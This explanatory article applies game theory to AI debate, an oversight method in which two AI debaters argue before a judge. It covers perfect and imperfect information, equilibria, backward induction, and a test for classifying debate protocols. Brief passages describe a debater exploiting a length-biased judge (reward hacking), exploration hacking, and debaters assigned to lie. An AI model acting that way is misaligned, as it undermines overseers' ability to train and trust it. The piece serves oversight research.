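# Perfect and imperfect information in formal models of AI debate

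## AI debate as a game

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and training rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and described it as a game in the mathematical sense, with players, moves and payoffs. Theorists have mostly kept to that description because it lets them use general results about games. Many of those results depend on whether players know everything that has happened so far when they choose a move, as they do in chess but not in poker. Whether debaters know this depends on the rules of the debate.

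The case for debate starts from the fact that some tasks are easier to judge than to perform. A person who can't steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it has done one and reward it accordingly. A very long proof is harder to judge because a reader may miss a subtle flaw. A second AI system might find the flaw, but the reader may be unable to tell whether its criticism is sound. The system that wrote the proof therefore replies, and the exchange continues until the disagreement is narrow enough for the reader to decide.

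### The rules of standard debate

The debaters go by the names Alice and Bob. In its simplest version the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript, which is the record of everything the debaters have said, and decides who won.
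5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that a passport would not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects a further statement to change the judge's mind. Alice should still lose if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

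Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, although some experiments assign one of them to lie. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The statements and the verdict are for training. Afterwards, a user can ask a trained debater for its answer and skip the statements and the verdict.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), each player's payoff is its probability of winning, p for Alice and 1 − p for Bob. The payoffs sum to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing which moves are best. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used the same scheme to train a Gemini model at Google DeepMind. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob reads the solution and criticises it, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice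 should win. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

### What a debater knows when it speaks

A *game tree* is a diagram of every way a game could go. It starts at a single point, branches at each move and ends in leaves, where the players receive their payoffs. In a debate, each branch is a statement that a debater could make, and each leaf gives the probability that Alice wins once the judge has read the transcript leading to it. Even a short debate in English has a tree far too large to draw, and one debate follows a single path through it. Much of Irving and colleagues' case rests on the argument that if both debaters choose their statements well, this path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves are good.

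A *history* is the sequence of moves from the start of the game to some point in the tree. "Alaska, Bali, passport" is a history in the vacation debate, and Bob moves next. Histories also include *chance moves*, random events that no player controls, such as a coin toss to decide who speaks first. Farina's MIT lecture notes, *Foundations of extensive-form games* (2024), treat chance as an extra player that picks its moves with fixed and known probabilities.

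An *information set* is a group of histories that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Suppose Bob has to write down a destination before reading Alice's. The histories "Alaska" and "Hawaii" then lie in one information set, because Bob does not know which one Alice wrote. Osborne (2005) points out in *Strategic and extensive games* that every history in the set must offer the same moves. Otherwise the player could use the list of options to tell the histories apart.

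A game has *perfect information* if every information set contains one history, so that whoever moves knows everything that has happened. The vacation debate has perfect information when Bob reads "Alaska" before answering and Alice reads "Bali" before objecting. A game has *imperfect information* if at least one information set contains two or more histories. A single hidden fact can make information imperfect. In Farina's example, a simplified poker with three cards, a player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent holds the king or the jack. Similarly, a debate has imperfect information if a debater cannot tell whether the opponent has read a certain document.

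A game has *perfect recall* if no player ever forgets what they knew or did earlier in the game. Farina's formal definition requires that all histories in a player's information set contain the same sequence of that player's own actions, since a player who remembered acting differently could tell the histories apart. A language model lacks perfect recall if its input no longer includes its own opening argument. Two debaters who speak simultaneously, each with the full record of earlier rounds, have perfect recall but imperfect information.

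### A judge who knows less than the debaters

A debate can be a game of perfect information even when the judge knows less than the debaters, which is the situation debate is designed for. Information sets belong to players, and theorists usually do not count the judge as a player. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) recommends treating the judge as a fixed part of the rules, a function that turns a transcript into a win probability for the debater Alice. On this view, a less informed judge changes the win probabilities at the leaves of the game tree but not the debaters' information sets.

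The experiment in the 2018 proposal is a clear example of a debate game with perfect information. Irving and colleagues showed both debaters a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and hid it from the judge, a small image classifier. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image and every pixel that either revealed, while the judge saw only the revealed pixels. After six pixels, the judge picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. In a sample game from OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a public summary of the work, Alice argues falsely for a 6 by revealing pixels along the bottom curve. Bob argues for a 5 by revealing the top right corner, which most sixes leave blank. The classifier alone was right 59.4 percent of the time on six random pixels,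 whereas the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

In Kovařík and Carey's formal model, chance draws a state of the world and both debaters see it, while the judge learns only the result of one experiment after the arguments end. They classify the argument phase, which begins once both answers are known, as a zero-sum game with perfect information. It would no longer have perfect information if each debater received only a partial observation of the world, which is one of the extensions they list. A judge who interrupts with questions can be modeled as a chance player with a fixed strategy.

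### Strategies, equilibrium and value

A *pure strategy* specifies one move at each of a player's information sets, including those that play may never reach. One pure strategy for Bob is to answer Bali if Alice says Alaska, and Alaska if Alice says anything else. A player using a *mixed strategy* randomises, either by drawing a pure strategy before the game or by drawing a move at each information set. Tossing a coin to choose between Bali and Hawaii is a mixed strategy for Bob. Osborne notes that the two methods of randomising produce the same outcomes in a large class of games. This class includes games with perfect recall.

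A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing theirs alone. Write W(α, β) for Alice's win probability when Alice plays α and Bob plays β. The pair (α\*, β\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every α and every β,

W(α, β\*) ≤ W(α\*, β\*) ≤ W(α\*, β).

The left-hand inequality means that Alice cannot raise the number by switching plans, and the right-hand one means that Bob cannot lower it. For example, a vacation debate might end after the two answers, with a judge who can rank any two destinations and gives ties to Alice. It is then an equilibrium for Alice to name the best destination and for Bob to plan to name a better one than Alice's whenever one exists. Alice would lose if she named anything worse, and Bob has no answer that beats the best. In an *ε-equilibrium*, which is a looser condition, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. With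 ε = 0.05, switching would win a debater at most five extra debates in a hundred on average.

John Nash proved in 1950 that a game in which each player has finitely many pure strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but all of them give Alice the same win probability, called the *value* of the game. With best play, Alice can guarantee at least this probability, and Bob can prevent a higher one. In the two-answer vacation debate, the value is 1.

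### Why the designers care about equilibria

In self-play training, a model repeatedly argues against a copy of itself, and each round of training makes the statements that won more likely. Self-play had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess, and Irving and colleagues hope it will bring debaters close to an equilibrium. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They conjecture that, if this claim holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. They refer to Nash equilibria instead of optimal play because some versions of debate have simultaneous turns, and because limited capacity can make a perfect-information game act like an imperfect-information one.

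Later theorists have turned the conjecture into a requirement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads the answering debater to the correct answer on almost all questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use such a result to argue that a system is safe. The developer would have to show that training reached an approximate equilibrium, and separately that the system errs on at most a small fraction of questions at any such equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make this argument convincingly. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them.

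Whether training reaches an equilibrium at all is less settled. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees it and describe a cycle that could prevent it, in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists convergence to an honest equilibrium as an open question. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. They construct problems that opposed debaters cannot learn but cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes.

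The kind of equilibrium matters too. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a debater's best plan whatever the opponent does. In the earlier prover-estimator protocol, Bob's winning reply to a dishonest Alice can depend in complicated ways on Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues consider dominant strategies much easier to train for.

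The DeepMind experiment offers some evidence on both points. Debate training kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer than training without a critic. It also raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers. But in preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Self-play in those runs was finding moves that worked better against that judge but were not more truthful.

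### One argument against one rebuttal

A very small debate can show the effect of changing the debaters' information. Alice claims that a piece of software is safe to install and has time for one of two arguments. In a1 she cites the tests that the software passed, and in a2 she cites a line-by-line review of its code. Bob has time for one of two rebuttals. In b1 he says that the reviewers skipped a file, and in b2 he says that the tests left out a common case. Rebuttal b1 damages a2 and b2 damages a1, but each does little against the other argument. The numbers below are illustrative and give Alice's probability of winning. Bob's is one minus that number.

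| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Alice plays a2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The table leaves open whether Bob hears Alice's argument before choosing a rebuttal. If Bob does, the tree looks like this:

```
                  Alice
                /       \
              a1         a2
              /           \
           Bob             Bob
          /   \           /   \
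        b1     b2       b1     b2
        0.9    0.3      0.4    0.7
```

Each of Bob's two positions is its own information set, so the game has perfect information. Bob has four pure strategies, one for each combination of a rebuttal to a1 and a rebuttal to a2.

If both debaters write at the same time, Bob must choose without knowing which argument Alice has made. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2006) explain that a perfect-information tree cannot represent two choices that players make in ignorance of each other, and that information sets supply what is missing. A dotted line joins the histories that Bob cannot tell apart:

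```
                  Alice
                /       \
              a1         a2
              /           \
           Bob . . . . . . Bob
          /   \           /   \
        b1     b2       b1     b2
        0.9    0.3      0.4    0.7
```

Alice is still at the top of the tree, but *Multi Agent Systems* (2006) points out that a tree for simultaneous choices may place either player first. Bob now has one information set and two pure strategies, b1 and b2, so he can no longer adapt his rebuttal to Alice's argument. The two games have different values even though Alice has the same two pure strategies in both trees and the leaves are identical.

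## How to test whether a debate protocol has perfect information

The written rules of a debate seldom include a game tree. Finding the information sets requires comparing the order of events with what each debater has read when it speaks. A list with one line per move is usually enough.

### The procedure

1. List every move in order, including chance moves such as the draw of a question or a coin toss for who speaks first. If two moves are simultaneous, treat one of them as coming first in secret.
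2. Beside each debater's decision, write down everything that earlier moves have settled and everything that the debater has seen.
3. Cross out any random event that neither debater learns of before the verdict, because the win probabilities at the leaves can average over it.
4. Mark every decision at which something is settled that the debater has not seen. The usual causes are simultaneous moves, facts that only one side has seen, and copies of a debater that have no memory of part of the debate.
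5. Check perfect recall: at each decision, does the debater still have its own earlier statements and everything it saw before?

If no decision has a mark, the game has perfect information. It also has perfect recall, since a debater who knows the whole history knows its own part in it. A single mark makes the information imperfect, but depending on where the mark is, the rest of the debate may still be a perfect-information game on its own.

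During a debate, a language model has seen whatever its input contains when it writes. In the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's input contains the mathematics problem, and Bob's contains the problem and her solution. The judge's eight votes come after the last statement, so step 3 removes them, and no decision has a mark.

Bob also reasons in a hidden chain of thought before he writes his critique. This is common in such experiments. For example, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also hid the debaters' scratch pads. Hidden reasoning does not need a line in the list, because it is part of a debater's strategy for choosing a move. A private web search does need a line, because it gives one debater a fact about the world that the other lacks.

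### The 2018 game

In the list for Irving and colleagues' game, no statement after the answers gets a mark, because the speaker has read everything before it.

The answering step is less clear, because the rules require two answers but do not fix their order. In the vacation example, Bob hears Alice's answer before giving his own, so the debate has no marks. If the debaters submitted their answers in sealed envelopes, only the answering step would get a mark.

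In the experiment with handwritten digits, both debaters state a digit before they reveal any pixels. This step is consistent with perfect information, even if neither debater hears the other's claim first. The honest debater has to state the correct digit, so only the liar has a choice to make. The liar sees the image, so it already knows what the honest debater will claim.

Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not commit to a digit and won whenever the judge guessed any wrong one. The honest debater's win rate fell by 14.5 percentage points to 74.4 percent with six pixels, and by 25.5 points to 59.7 percent with four. The liar had no secret digit in this version, since any wrong guess would do. The new rule therefore changed the win probabilities at the leaves of the game tree but not the information sets.

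### Kovařík and Carey's formal game

Kovařík and Carey removed the ambiguity about the answers by writing debate down as a formal game. They separate what a designer has to accept from what a designer can choose. The fixed part, which they call the debate environment, consists of:

- a set W of possible worlds, with a probability distribution π over them;
- a set of questions and a set of answers;
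- a function τ that measures how far an answer is from the truth in a given world;
- a set of experiments that the judge could perform, each of which narrows down which world is the real one.

If the question is which restaurant to visit, a world describes the restaurants and the diner's tastes, τ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be at a given restaurant, and an experiment might compare two menus. The designer chooses the question, the legal answers, the language of the arguments, the rules for what a debater may say next, the condition that ends the debate, the policy for selecting an experiment, and the payoffs.

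The game then runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a world w from π, and both debaters see w and the question q.
2. The debaters simultaneously pick answers a₁ and a₂.
3. They alternate arguments x₁, x₂, and so on until the ending condition holds. The question, answers and arguments together form the transcript t.
4. The judge performs one experiment, which depends on t, and learns its result.
5. Alice receives a payoff u between −1 and 1 that depends on t and the result, and Bob receives −u.
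6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, with ties broken at random. The error of the debate is the distance τ between this outcome and the truth.

If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, an average payoff of u corresponds to a win probability of (1 + u)/2. Applying the test gives this list:

| Move | Already settled | What the mover has seen | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance draws the world | q | Not applicable | None |
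| Alice answers | q, w | q, w | None |
| Bob answers | q, w, a₁ | q, w | Simultaneous move |
| A debater makes an argument | q, w, a₁, a₂, earlier arguments | All of these | None |
| The judge performs an experiment | The whole transcript | Not a debater's decision | None |

The judge performs the experiment late and learns something new, but the experiment gets no mark because both debaters can work out the result in advance. They know the world and the policy for selecting experiments.

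#### Two phases

Kovařík and Carey split debate into an *answering phase* and an *argumentation phase* because of the single mark. Once the question, the world and both answers are fixed, the payoffs depend only on the arguments that follow, and each debater hears every argument. The argumentation phase is therefore a zero-sum game with perfect information. Its value v\* depends on the question q, the world w, and the answers a₁ and a₂.

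Debaters who expect both sides to argue optimally can replace the argumentation phase with its value. The answering phase then becomes a *matrix game*, a table with a row for each answer Alice could give and a column for each answer Bob could give. Each cell contains the value of the argument that would follow those two answers.

The table is simpler still if a coin toss decides who argues first and the rules treat both debaters alike. Swapping the two answers then changes only the sign of the payoff, so v\*(a₂, a₁) = −v\*(a₁, a₂). Identical answers give 0, and the value of the whole game is 0, which means each debater wins with probability one half.

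Suppose the only legal answers are Alaska and Bali, and Bali wins 70 percent of well-argued debates against Alaska. Alice then gets 0.4 on average if she says Bali and Bob says Alaska, −0.4 in the reverse case, and 0 if they agree. Bali is the better choice for each debater whatever the other says, so neither needs to randomise even though they move simultaneously. With three answers, there can be a cycle in which each answer beats one rival and loses to the other. A debater who always gave the same answer would then lose to an opponent who expected it.

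The split is useful because games with hidden moves can be hard to solve in general, while matrix games and perfect-information games have standard solution methods. The split works only because both debaters observe the state of the world.

#### The extensions

Kovařík and Carey list several ways to make the game more realistic, which are easy to classify with this test. If one debater sees the other's answer before choosing its own, each debater knows all earlier moves whenever it acts, so the entire game has perfect information.

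Under partial observation, Alice sees I₁(w) and Bob sees I₂(w) instead of the full world w. The paper describes this case as especially relevant to questions about human preferences, such as the choice of restaurant. Unless the two observations give Alice and Bob the same knowledge, marks appear in both phases. The phases are also no longer separable, because Alice can treat Bob's answer as a clue to what he observed. She can no longer work out the value of the argument from the two answers alone.

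Questions from the judge that both debaters hear add lines to the list but no marks, whereas a private question to Bob gives him knowledge that Alice lacks. The two remaining extensions don't change what the debaters know when they speak. They are experiments with dangerous side effects, which can set the payoffs directly, and other rules for adopting an answer.

### OpenAI's 2019 rules

The debate rules that a team at OpenAI was using by the end of 2019 get marks in every round. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's experiments with human debaters on physics puzzles. The team worried that speaking first or last would give a debater an advantage, so it wanted both debaters to move simultaneously, each making a case and attacking the other's.

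Each round starts with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. The round then has these steps:

1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters.
2. Both simultaneously write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. If the depth limit allows, one challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round. Otherwise the judge decides.

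In one example, one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20 and the other says there are eight. While writing their arguments, neither knows how the other will break up the count. They find out before writing their objections, but neither then knows what the other will attack. The argument and objection steps are therefore each marked as simultaneous. With a depth limit of three, a debate can run to four rounds and so contain eight simultaneous steps.

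The order of concessions is unspecified, as the order of answers was in 2018. If both debaters concede or challenge without seeing each other's decisions, that step gets a mark too. The choice of which objection to pursue gets no mark, because both sides know the result before the next round. The dishonest debater is assumed to make this choice, which is a conservative assumption.

Each of these secrets lasts for one step, after which both debaters have read everything. Perfect recall also holds, so this part of the protocol is a sequence of matrix games. In cross-examination, a debater may question a copy of its opponent instead of making an argument. The copy is taken from just after the opponent wrote an earlier passage and has no information about what happened later, so if it counts as the same player as the opponent, that player has forgotten part of the game and perfect recall fails.

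Repeated questions can be a less obvious source of imperfect information. The questioner may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever reply it prefers. If the opponent sees only that reply, only the questioner knows the others.

It was reasonable to accept simultaneous moves in exchange for symmetry between the debaters. Kenton and colleagues, whose protocol has perfect information, attribute Bob's advantage in their experiment to his being able to read Alice's solution and adapt his critique to it. Alice has to write a solution that will survive any critique he might choose.

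### Protocols with random draws

Random draws in the middle of a debate are easy to misclassify. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. For example, Alice might say that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she relies on must then fail to support it, so one random pick has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing her.

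Bob's random choice of sub-claim gets no mark, because Alice knows which one he picked before she continues. The protocol has perfect information if both debaters keep the full record. Bob randomises because he may lack the computing power to work out which sub-claim is false, not because any earlier moves are hidden from him.

The prover-estimator protocol fails the test. Alice again breaks a claim into sub-claims, but here Bob assigns probabilities to them and Alice says whether his estimates are too high or too low. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the rules as mathematical functions whose inputs are what the mover has seen, which makes the test easier to apply. Alice's opening answer is A(x) and Bob's opening estimate is B(x), where x is the question. Neither function takes the other's output as an input, so the two moves are effectively simultaneous.

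The last round adds a different kind of mark, because the protocol checks the final sub-claim by running Alice again "with no other debate context", which amounts to questioning a copy without memory. The soundness proof also assumes that Bob can choose his strategy after Alice has fixed hers. This assumption does not belong in the list, because it does not let Bob see any additional move during a debate.

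### Common mistakes

The list needs "seen" entries only for Alice and Bob, because the judge is not a player. People applying these definitions for the first time often mistakenly count the judge's ignorance as imperfect information.

The debaters' uncertainty about the judge is a separate matter. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who know only that the judge's rule belongs to a given set, and who learn more about it from each verdict. If the debaters shared a probability for each rule in the set, the judge's rule would be another random draw that neither of them sees, and they could average over the possible rules. Lechner and colleagues assign no such probabilities and count mistakes in the worst case. Their debaters have to learn about the judge's rule even when every statement is public.

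Simultaneous opening answers are easy to overlook because the long exchange that follows is often sequential. A description such as "each debater states an answer" could mean that the debaters answer simultaneously or in turn. The code or prompts show which is the case. If Bob's prompt does not contain Alice's answer, the answers are simultaneous, even if the program generated hers first.

A shared transcript can also mislead, because it doesn't show what each debater had read when it spoke. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten language models debated six policy motions in three rounds. Each model could read all earlier rounds but not its opponent's speech in the current one. A reader who saw only the transcript might take the speeches for replies to one another, although every round was simultaneous. The experimenters chose this design for fairness and "information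 symmetry". Such symmetry is compatible with imperfect information, since neither debater can see the other's current speech.

A transcript also does not show private documents, search results or discarded answers from cross-examination. Different models may have learned different facts in training.

### Which features break perfect information

In the table, every debate has finitely many possible moves. Such a debate with perfect information always has an equilibrium in pure strategies, which one can find by working backwards from the verdicts.

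| Feature of the protocol | Breaks perfect information? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters alternate and read everything | No | Nothing |
| The judge knows less than the debaters | No | Nothing in the game's structure, though verdicts may be less accurate |
| The judge votes at random after the last statement | No | Nothing |
| A random draw during the debate that both debaters see | No | Nothing |
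| The judge asks questions that both debaters hear | No | Nothing |
| Hidden reasoning without private facts | No | Nothing |
| Simultaneous opening answers | Yes, at that step | The guarantee of a pure equilibrium for the answers; the later arguments keep theirs |
| Simultaneous arguments or objections | Yes, in each such round | The guarantee of a pure equilibrium; solving round by round still works |
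| Private documents, searches or questions from the judge | Yes, until both sides know the contents | The ability to solve later parts of the debate separately |
| A debater's input omits its own earlier statements | Yes | Perfect recall, and with it the equivalence of the two ways of randomising |
| Questions to a copy without later memory | Yes | Perfect recall, or the two-player form if the copy counts as a separate player |

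## Solving a debate in which every move is visible

*Backward induction* solves a perfect-information debate by working back through its game tree from the verdicts to the opening statement.

In the debate about the safety of a piece of software, suppose Alice speaks first and Bob hears her argument. If she cites the tests (a1), Bob compares 0.9 with 0.3 and picks rebuttal b2, which leaves her with 0.3. If she cites the review (a2), he compares 0.4 with 0.7 and picks b1, which leaves her with 0.4. Alice can foresee both replies, so she is choosing between 0.3 and 0.4. She plays a2, Bob replies with b1, and the value of the debate is 0.4.

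```
               Alice: 0.4
                /       \
              a1         a2
              /           \
         Bob: 0.3       Bob: 0.4
          /   \           /   \
        b1     b2       b1     b2
        0.9    0.3      0.4    0.7
```

Bob's full strategy is "b2 after a1, b1 after a2". His reply to a1 matters even though Alice never plays a1. If he planned to answer a1 with b1, she would switch to a1 and win 90 percent of the time.

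### Why a pure equilibrium always exists

The same procedure works for any finite debate with perfect information. Give each history h a number V(h), starting from the end:

- If the debate is over at h, V(h) is Alice's win probability.
- If Alice moves at h, V(h) is the largest value among the histories she can move to.
- If Bob moves at h, V(h) is the smallest such value.
- If chance moves at h, V(h) is the average of the values that can follow, weighted by their probabilities.

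The proof shows that from any history h, Alice has a pure plan that guarantees her at least V(h), and Bob has a pure plan that holds her to at most V(h). This is true when the debate is over, since no moves remain. Now suppose it is true for every history with at most k moves to go, and take a history h with k + 1 moves to go.

If Alice moves at h, she guarantees herself V(h) by picking the move with the largest value and then following the plan she already has from there. For each move she could make, Bob has a plan that holds her to that move's value, which is at most V(h). If Bob moves, the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. If chance moves, both debaters follow their plans for the outcome, and their guarantees average to V(h). At the start of the debate, the two plans form an equilibrium because Alice can't get more than V against Bob's plan, and Bob can't push her below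 V against hers.

This proof relies on perfect information at one point. Each debater has a separate plan for every branch, and has to know which branch the debate has taken to follow the right plan.

Etessami, in *Games of Perfect Information*, uses this argument to prove Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem, which covers games with chance moves and any number of players. Textbooks often credit the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the article and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win, and argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. The first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

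Backward induction produces plans that are optimal from every history, including those that good play never reaches. Game theorists call an equilibrium made of such plans *subgame perfect*. In a debate, Bob's plan therefore contains the best reply to each lie, even if Alice never lies. Irving and colleagues worry that honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, which would mean losing this part of the plan.

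A game in which every move is visible can have several pure equilibria. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) gives the example of Matching Pennies played in turns, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The second player sees the first coin and always wins, so the first player does equally well with heads or tails, and either choice can be part of an equilibrium. If the players show their coins simultaneously, the game has no pure equilibrium.

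### The order of speaking

Suppose Bob must publish his criticism before Alice chooses her argument. If he attacks the review (b1), she cites the tests and wins with probability 0.9. If he attacks the tests (b2), she cites the review and wins with probability 0.7. Bob prefers b2, so the value is 0.7. With the same arguments and judge, Alice wins 40 percent of debates when she speaks first and 70 percent when she speaks second.

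When each debater speaks once, a debater never does worse by going second, because it can always ignore what it has heard. In longer debates, Irving and colleagues expect that the order could favour either debater. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the order favoured the second debater. With four pixels and a liar who did not have to commit to a digit, the honest debater won 68.4 percent of debates when it moved second and 51.0 percent when it moved first. When the liar had to commit, the figures were much closer, at 86.7 and 83.8 percent.

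A designer can correct for the effect of speaking order without giving up perfect information. If a public coin toss decides who speaks first, the software debate has a value of 0.55, the average of 0.4 and 0.7. Irving and colleagues suggest holding two debates with the order swapped and judging them together, although the judge then has twice as much to read. They also mention *komi*, the points Go players give to whoever moves second. In a debate, komi would require a judge who scores the debaters instead of only picking a winner.

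### Trees too large to search

Backward induction visits every history once, which is quick for a tree with four leaves but impractical for most real games. Etessami estimates that a chess tree 200 moves deep has 5²⁰⁰ positions, even with about five moves to consider at each turn.

A program can skip some branches. Suppose Alice has worked out that a2 is worth 0.4 and starts to examine a1. Once she sees that Bob can hold her to 0.3 by answering with b2, she can drop a1 without looking at b1. Programmers call this *alpha-beta pruning*. A program can also stop at a fixed depth and estimate who is ahead, or examine only a sample of continuations.

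Before each move, Irving and colleagues' digit debaters sampled 10,000 continuations and had the judge evaluate the position at the end of each. This was feasible because the judge was a small image classifier. A person can't give 10,000 verdicts per statement, so the proposal includes training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates.

### "There is" and "for all"

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with n, the length of the question. Growth is *polynomial* if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

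To compare debate with these classes, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Alice argues that the answer to question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no.

| Statements | Condition for "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One by Alice | There is an x such that H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| One by Alice, then one by Bob | There is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
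| A polynomial number, in turn | There is an x such that for all y there is a z such that … | PSPACE |

The conditions in the table describe backward induction in a tree whose leaves are all 0 or 1. "There is" corresponds to Alice choosing the largest value, and "for all" to Bob choosing the smallest. Irving and colleagues conclude that for any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal debaters settle it in a polynomial number of statements. The result depends on older work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) calls that work fundamental to the connection between games and complexity.

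Debates of this kind can only decide problems in PSPACE. A computer can carry out the backward induction one branch at a time, storing only the current transcript and the best value found so far at each point along it. The transcript has polynomial length, so polynomial memory is enough, even though the calculation may take exponential time.

A short debate can replace a huge calculation, such as counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half, Alice splits her count for it in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

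Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when in fact there are six:

| Range | Alice's count | Her split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Fifteen is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would have chosen the range that contained it. If she had told the truth, no choice of Bob's would have led to a false count. A debate about all numbers below 2ⁿ takes n rounds, so one about all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100. The judge checks some additions and tests one number.

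The debaters have a harder job, because Alice needs the true counts and Bob has to know which half is wrong. In the theorem, both have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy for what trained models might do.

### A judge whose verdicts vary

The program H always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, but people and language models do not. Their randomness may change the kind of game, depending on when the random event happens and who learns of it.

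#### A coin tossed at the verdict

In the simplest case, the judge reads the transcript and then decides partly at random. The win probabilities at the leaves already average over this randomness, so backward induction finds a pure equilibrium, as it did for the software debate.

#### A hidden judge

The random event can also come first. Suppose an office assigns one of two equally likely judges before the debate, and neither debater knows which. The entries are again Alice's win probabilities:

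| | Judge 1, b1 | Judge 1, b2 | Judge 2, b1 | Judge 2, b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Alice plays a2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

This game technically has imperfect information because, after hearing a1, Bob cannot tell the history "Judge 1, a1" from "Judge 2, a1". But neither debater can act on the difference, so any pair of plans, one for each debater, produces the same statements in front of either judge. Alice's overall win probability is therefore the average of her win probabilities with the two judges, and it would be the same if the office assigned the judge after the last statement.

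Averaging the two tables gives the table from the software debate. For example, the entry for a1 against b1 is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The value is again 0.4 if Alice speaks first and 0.7 if Bob does, and both versions have pure equilibria. This is why step 3 of the test for perfect information can cross out such events.

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) relies on a secret of this kind. The judge is a machine whose memory does not grow with the input. The debaters simulate another machine that reads the input at several places at once, and Alice reports what it reads at each place. The judge can follow only one place, which it picks secretly at the start of each round. Alice loses if she misreports what the machine reads there.

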